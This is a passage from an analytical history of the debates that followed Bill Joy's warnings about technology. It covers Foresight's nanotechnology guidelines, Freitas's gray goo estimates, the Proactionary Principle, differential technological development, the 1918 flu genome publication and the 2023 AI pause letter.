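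Foresight modeled its guidelines on those that the US National Institutes of Health issued for recombinant DNA research, which privately funded scientists had followed voluntarily. But Foresight wanted more than voluntary compliance. Developers would guard their designs and, where possible, share the means of developing molecular manufacturing only with responsible parties that had agreed to the rules. The finished products would be freely available unless they endangered global security. Later versions of the guidelines might involve random inspections and stiff penalties. Joy had also asked for inspections and limits on dangerous knowledge, so his position was closer to Foresight's than one would guess from the arguments on the extropians' list.

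Foresight disagreed with him more clearly about bans. The participants wrote that a 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but that under a 99.99 percent effective ban, the 0.01 percent who evaded it would develop and deploy the technology. They feared that a treaty would disadvantage only the countries that followed the rules. They saw reasonable arguments on both sides, and as a group they did not endorse a treaty.

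The same objection applies to their own rule. If 0.01 percent of developers ignore the prohibition on replicators that can live in the wild, they can still build gray goo. Foresight's approach is better than a general ban only because the law-abiding majority would also have nanotechnology and could use it for defence. The argument also leaves out the delay a ban could cause. A few evaders with no suppliers or published research to draw on would probably take much longer to develop the technology than an open industry would, and Joy could reasonably count that as a success.

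One of Joy's suggestions in May was to require developers to carry insurance, so that they would have to pay for the risks they create. No insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere, so requiring coverage for it would amount to a ban, much as strict liability would in Forrest's analysis. A policy with a limit would still give developers a reason to avoid smaller accidents. Draft 3.7 proposed insurance discounts for developers who certify that they follow the guidelines, and mentioned insurance requirements as a possible way to enforce later versions.

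The guidelines had some influence. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000, although both men worked there and had helped draft them. The physicist Freeman Dyson found the rules perhaps "a bit too cautious", but thought people could relax them with experience. In 2003 the guidelines helped shape an amendment in the US House of Representatives that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, encryption and defences. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

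### How fast gray goo could spread

Freitas tried to replace the general argument about gray goo with numbers. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which is dated April 2000 and cites Joy's essay, he calculated how quickly replicators could consume the living world, a process he called global ecophagy.

He began with the smallest machine he thought could do this. It would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg and take about 100 seconds to copy itself, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. He estimated the mass of all living things at 5×10¹⁵ kg. About 23 percent of this is carbon, the main material of the machines, so their total mass could reach about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg. If every new part starts work as soon as it exists, the mass M of the machines grows according to

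M = M₀·e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the time elapsed and τ is the replication time. It follows that t = τ·ln(M/M₀). The final mass is about 7×10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. With τ = 100 seconds, the conversion takes about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, the population doubles every 100 seconds, and the same growth takes about three hours.

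Exponential growth leaves little time to react. By the same formula, the machines would have only a thousandth of their final mass about 12 minutes before reaching it.

Freitas estimated that machines released in one place and carried by the wind would need weeks to spread around the globe. But if an attacker released them at many sites about 20 km apart, they would need only about 40 minutes to cover the gaps.

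Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. If the machines replicated too fast, they would boil or burn the living matter they needed as raw material. If they spread slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming, they would take about 20 months. Freitas took that much warming to be close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring. Machines that spread faster would release heat faster, so the authorities could detect them sooner.

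Twenty months is therefore how long a fairly inconspicuous attack would take, not the shortest time possible. In another of his examples, average surface temperatures reach 27°C, and the stage limited by heat lasts about seven months. That stage begins when the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of the mass of living things. By his formula, widely scattered machines could reach that weight in under two hours.

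The result also depends on the machines wasting energy. Drexler had suggested that molecular manufacturing might in theory release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and thought machines complex enough to digest every kind of living matter would probably be wasteful.

Freitas's most worrying case was solar-powered replicators that float in the air, build themselves from its gases rather than from living things, and blot out the sun. Existing instruments could detect a one percent loss of sunlight after about 1.85 days, but complete darkness would follow about 3.5 hours later. He thought better dust monitors could give much earlier warning. He proposed that a million sites around the world launch nanorobots carrying a fine net, which would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The defenders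 would need about 88,000 tonnes of these robots ready in advance.

Freitas concluded that early detection appeared possible in every scenario he examined. But this assumes vigilant monitoring of the land, sea and air, and defensive nanomachines as advanced as the attackers', neither of which existed in 2000. His calculation gives a rough idea of what people would have to build to survive gray goo.

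Freitas did not think defences were enough. His first policy recommendation was "an immediate international moratorium" on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware, meaning autonomous replicators that forage for their materials. He exempted software simulations and purely biological work, which already had guidelines. He also called for satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and for a long-term research programme on defence. The moratorium is fine-grained relinquishment, but it goes further than Foresight's guidelines because he wanted an international halt at once.

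### Whether more technology closes the window

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and member of the Foresight Institute's board, disagreed with Joy. In a passage quoted in Foresight's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he suggested that we may have too little technology rather than too much. He thought dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have the advantage at first, but people could probably contain them once the technology matured. Limits like Joy's might slow constructive technologies and so lengthen this "window of vulnerability".

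Limits would lengthen the window only if they delayed defence more than attack. If they delayed both equally, the window would open later but last just as long. Reynolds had a reason to expect defence to be delayed more, since people who obey a ban are more likely to work on defence than people who break it. Reynolds and Kopel added that outlaws could do the research on small budgets in places that are hard to find. But this would also make it hard to enforce Freitas's moratorium or Foresight's rule against wild replicators.

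Joy feared that a defensive shield could develop an autoimmune disorder, in which case the window might never close. He quoted the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a total missile defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would produce much worse weapons as a by-product.

Freitas's defences answer part of this objection. His net-carrying robots could not replicate, so they could not multiply out of control as their targets could. Defenders could also build large stocks of them in advance, and disabling a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one.

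But the defenses could still harm things they were supposed to protect. Freitas had to plan for insects and birds caught in the net with replicators in their airways. To guard against a malicious attack, he considered using about 10²¹ nanorobots to inspect every cell on Earth, except bacterial cells, about once a year. Whoever controlled that system would have machines inside every living person. Freitas listed reliable ways of telling friend from foe as a subject for future research, which is close to admitting that the autoimmune problem Joy had raised was unsolved.

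Reynolds's argument is strongest for defences that are useless as weapons, such as heat-detecting satellites. It is weaker when the defenders need the attackers' technology, because faster progress then also brings the danger sooner. Kurzweil's plan to gain time for defence through fine-grained limits depends on the same distinction, which Nick Bostrom later made central to differential technological development.

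### Factories without replicators

In June 2004 Drexler, whose book had made gray goo famous, tried to remove gray goo from the debate. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need small free-floating replicators and could instead use simple robot arms in a desktop-sized factory. According to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, and the factory would need a supply of purified raw materials.

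Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still thought that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, but that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering, because machines that cannot replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient. If he was right, developers would lose almost nothing by obeying Foresight's rule against wild replicators. Malicious people would still have a reason to break it, though they would have to do the engineering themselves.

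Drexler now thought the chief danger was how people might choose to use nanotechnology amid economic and strategic competition. Phoenix warned that factories of this kind could make powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities and lead to an arms race or war. Since those weapons would not replicate, the ban on wild replicators would not cover them.

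## From relinquishment to the Proactionary Principle

In 2004, the year Drexler and Phoenix tried to dispel fears of gray goo, Max More published the Proactionary Principle, a rule for decisions about any new technology. He offered it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which the possibility of serious harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. More wrote it against an opponent other than Joy, although it could easily be mistaken for his final answer to Joy.

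### Precaution and relinquishment

The precautionary principle has no single wording. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak form. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it leaves the choice of measures open.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More distinguished the weak form from the strong by whether the possible harm must be serious or irreversible. He also quoted, without saying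 who held it, an even stricter version that would permit no new technology until scientists had proved it would cause no harm.

Joy's relinquishment differs from all of these. The precautionary principle deals with uncertainty about whether an activity is harmful, so regulators can lift a restriction once evidence shows the activity is safe. Joy worried most about deliberate misuse. Proof that a laboratory machine is safe in normal use would not have reassured him if its owner could also use it to make a plague. Precautionary measures can also be mild, such as a warning label or closer monitoring, whereas relinquishment means not developing the technology.

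In another respect Joy asked for less than the Wingspread Statement, which covers any harm, because he wanted to give up only technologies that were too dangerous. Opponents of genetically modified crops often cited the precautionary principle, but Joy thought one such crop, golden rice, was probably a good thing. More agreed with him about golden rice, and later quoted one of its inventors, Ingo Potrykus, who called applying the precautionary principle in science "basically anti-science".

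### The Vital Progress Summit

The Proactionary Principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held online from 15 to 29 February 2004. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) announced two targets. One was *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics had questioned the use of medicine to improve healthy people and extend their lives. The other was the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against biotechnology. The organisers planned a separate reply to each, and More's principle became the reply to the second.

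More's own account agrees with this. In every version, he wrote that the principle emerged from the Summit's critical discussion of the precautionary principle, and he named neither Joy nor the Council.

Joy did come up in the discussions around it. Kurzweil's (2004) *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* was a response to *Beyond Therapy*, but most of it was about relinquishment. He rejected Joy's version by name, using the same arguments as in 2000. He also rejected the position of Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who thought we already had enough technology and compared it to beer, which is good until about the eighth. Kurzweil replied that this ignored how much suffering remained. He expected that when gray goo arrived, we would also have "blue goo" (police nanobots) to fight it. He wanted society to make keeping ahead of such threats its highest priority of the century.

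More (2004), in *Caution and the Way Forward*, argued mainly against Leon Kass, the Council's chairman, who feared that longer lives and other enhancements might dehumanise us, a fear close to Joy's second. More mentioned Joy only once, when he likened the most extreme precautions to "relinquishment of the Bill Joy variety" and warned that they are very risky. He thus treated relinquishment as an extreme form of precaution, and his warning resembles his 2000 objection about the harm of stopping. But he never said that he devised the Proactionary Principle to answer Joy.

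### More's rules

The first version had seven rules:

- Freedom to innovate is valuable, so people who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof.
- Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception, and allow for common biases.
- Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
- Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
- Count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, and the risks of whatever would replace it.
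- Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, and keep the restriction in proportion. If the activity also has benefits, discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it.
- When choosing among restrictions, put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones. Human "and other intelligent life" comes before other species.

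More complained that users of the precautionary principle imagine the worst that a new technology could do and assume that restricting it will do no harm. He thought that spending resources on speculative dangers took them away from real ones, such as hunger and infection. He later applied the principle to past inventions and thought it would have blocked aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs.

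This is a good objection to demanding proof of safety in advance, since people often have to try a technology to learn whether it is safe. It does not apply to the Rio Declaration, which would have allowed a government to test penicillin and then approve it. Most of Max More's examples count only against the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, though he said that all versions were inadequate.

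More revised his principle several times. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), dated July, refers to nine rules but lists ten. Under the added rules, which concern method, decision makers should use objective and simple procedures, listen to everyone affected, and set a trigger for revisiting the decision later. In November, More posted another draft, also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), to the extropians' list for comment. It merged two overlapping rules about priorities and added one on letting people make trade-offs according to their own values.

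The most important change for the dispute with Joy came in *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), where More required that any justified restriction apply "as narrowly as possible consistent with being effective". This would allow Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment if someone first showed that it was needed.

More's chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reduced the ten rules to five "Pro-Actions". He wanted organisations to keep tracking a technology after its release, and anyone who caused harm to make restitution swiftly. He addressed the burden of proof in a preamble instead, but still placed it on the people who wanted a restriction.

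### When a mistake cannot be corrected

The main criticism of the Proactionary Principle concerns this burden of proof. Regulators can lift a mistaken ban, but nobody can correct the mistake of permitting a technology that kills everybody. It therefore seems reckless to require proof from those who want restrictions when the possible harm is irreversible.

Several of More's other rules add to the problem. An unprecedented catastrophe is always hypothetical and may be neither immediate nor certain, so his rules can give it low priority on all three counts. More also told decision makers to prefer the measure with the highest expectation value, which is its average benefit weighted by probability. But he told them to find it by favouring the more certain threats, which can lead them to a measure with a lower value. Suppose one measure is sure to save 1,000 people and another has one chance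 in 1,000 of saving six billion. The second saves six million people on average, but favouring certainty would mean choosing the first.

More had some answers to this. In every version of the Principle, he gave irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. In 2013 he added that a claim of irreversibility may be false, and that an irreversible change may not matter much. He also mentioned three ways technology might cause our extinction: superintelligent AI, runaway nanomachines and engineered viruses. Joy had warned of the same dangers, though More did not mention him. More thought we should discuss them without becoming obsessive, because "stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky". He argued that if some groups are going to develop superbugs, we need faster and more powerful ways to identify and defeat them.

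False claims of irreversible harm are a reason to check whether a harm is really irreversible, but they do not settle who should bear the burden of proof when we cannot find out in time. Max More gave a better reply when he remarked that progress is not inevitable over years and decades, which is long enough to determine whether people now alive live or die. If a cure comes too late, the death of the person who needed it is irreversible. Wrongly delaying a technology and wrongly allowing one are therefore both partly irreversible mistakes, though only extinction ends the search for cures.

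Restitution doesn't help either, since nobody could pay or collect it after an extinction. Joy had made a similar point about markets in a Wired interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003). He complained that markets leave out catastrophic events and "the value of our survival". He said investors kept putting money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics because they would not have to pay the bill.

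### Regulation and the order of inventions

By then, two transhumanists had suggested policies between Joy's and More's. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, published "Relinquishment or Regulation" in 2001. He rejected bans on whole technologies but did not share the extropians' trust in markets. He wanted governments to regulate dangerous technologies internationally. Joy had also asked for international inspections, but Hughes's regulators would supervise technologies that people continued to develop, so that society could benefit from them. They would still have to find small groups that hide their work, a difficulty that More and others raised against Joy.

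In his paper "Existential Risks" (2002), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers have the means of attack.

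Bostrom agreed with More that permanent bans would fail, and with Joy that some technologies deserve to be held back. Because he aimed only at delay, a restriction that some people evade could still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare. More's rules, in contrast, favour innovation by default, including innovation that helps attackers. Bostrom's proposal is difficult to apply because somebody has to predict whether a piece of research will help attackers or defenders, and it may help both.

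### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2000, Joy denied that he wanted a research ban. According to the Foresight Institute, he added that reason had taught us to develop these tools and that we would be in peril if we did not use reason to manage them. But in a debate at Carnegie Mellon University at about the same time, he said that some limits were needed on the information that individuals can access.

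In the 2003 interview, Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, but he no longer looked to the state for enforcement: "I'm not saying the government should do it." He wanted scientists to police themselves, with a Hippocratic oath and international organisations to promote ethical behaviour. This was much milder than the inspections he had called for in 2000. He had written two book manuscripts since the essay and was holding back the second because he was not satisfied with its prescriptions. He was still angry with scientists who wanted to publish the gene sequences of pathogens online, and predicted that after one serious accident we would want to jail them.

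In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The US Department of Health and Human Services put the virus's full genome in GenBank, a public database, as the journal Science had required for publishing the research. On 9 October, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) reported that Kurzweil wanted immediate steps to remove the data. Eight days later he and Joy protested together in the New York Times.

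Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called the publication "extremely foolish". They thought the genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb for two reasons. Someone could make the virus without anything as rare as the plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, most easily by adding its eight genes to an ordinary flu virus. The virus could also kill tens of millions of people or more, while a bomb in a modern city might kill a million.

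Defenders of publication said that it would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy answered that researchers could publish particular insights, such as a mutation that helps explain why the virus was so deadly, without the complete recipe, and perhaps share the full genome with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. Kurzweil and Joy also called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. They conceded that the genome, once published, would be hard to withdraw.

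Both men had made concessions. Joy had written in 2000 that people could not develop defences against such technologies in time, but now he wanted a huge programme to develop them. Kurzweil had told the Vital Progress Summit 20 months earlier that software viruses were under control because knowledge about them was widely available, and that restricting it would have favoured the attackers. Now he wanted to restrict knowledge of a biological virus. He could reconcile the two positions by pointing out that approved scientists would still get the genome, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve.

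Joy and Kurzweil were very close on influenza, but they might still have disagreed about nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which their 2005 article does not discuss. They objected only to publishing the virus's genome, not to reconstructing the virus. Joy's 2000 proposal to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge could have stopped the research itself, whereas Kurzweil could count the policy Joy endorsed in 2005 as fine-grained relinquishment.

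The case is harder to settle under More's rules, which would put the burden of proof on Kurzweil and Joy. They could easily show that the harm would be severe, but not that an attack was probable. A natural pandemic was the better established threat, which counts in favour of publishing. But More also asked for restrictions in proportion to the danger, and theirs would have kept much of the scientific benefit. The result depends on how one treats the uncertainty, which counts against the restriction under More's burden of proof but would be no excuse for inaction under the weak precautionary principle.

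Publishing the genome was also irreversible, whereas officials who withheld it could have released it a year later. That July, More had added his rule about revisiting decisions, but it would have been useful here only if officials had first decided to wait.

Kurzweil did not change his mind. When he reprinted the article in December 2020, during another pandemic, he wrote that the issue was just as important as it had been 15 years earlier.

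### Pausing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kurzweil declined to sign. He said that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion, and that anyone who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also cited AI's benefits in medicine, education and energy, and thought people could address the safety concerns in a more tailored way.

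Kurzweil had given Joy much the same answer in 2000, but the letter asked for much less than Joy had. A six-month pause on the largest systems leaves most AI research alone and has an end date, so Kurzweil's old objections to abandoning a whole field apply only in part. Those who pause still risk falling behind if others do not.

More answered the new worries about AI in a 2023 article, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The futurist David Wood thought it deserved attention but objected to how it framed the choice. Replying in *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) took More to imply that humanity's only options are to try to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry to get its benefits. If Wood read him correctly, More left out the narrow and proportionate restrictions that his own Proactionary Principle allows.

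In January 2026, More debated AI online with three other veterans of the extropians' list, including Yudkowsky, who now wants an international treaty to prevent superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More stressed the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, he said, and such an AI could help. This repeats his "serial extinction" argument of 2000, and it still does not show that the harm from a delay would outweigh the risk the delay might avoid.

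Joy does not seem to have said publicly whether AI developers should pause. His entry at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences says he is working on a memoir that will update the thoughts in his Wired essay. He has also given a talk on 50 years of computing, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* carries an abstract in which he promised some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI. The same page says he is an investor in Nodra AI and advises it without pay, so he presumably does not want all AI work to stop.
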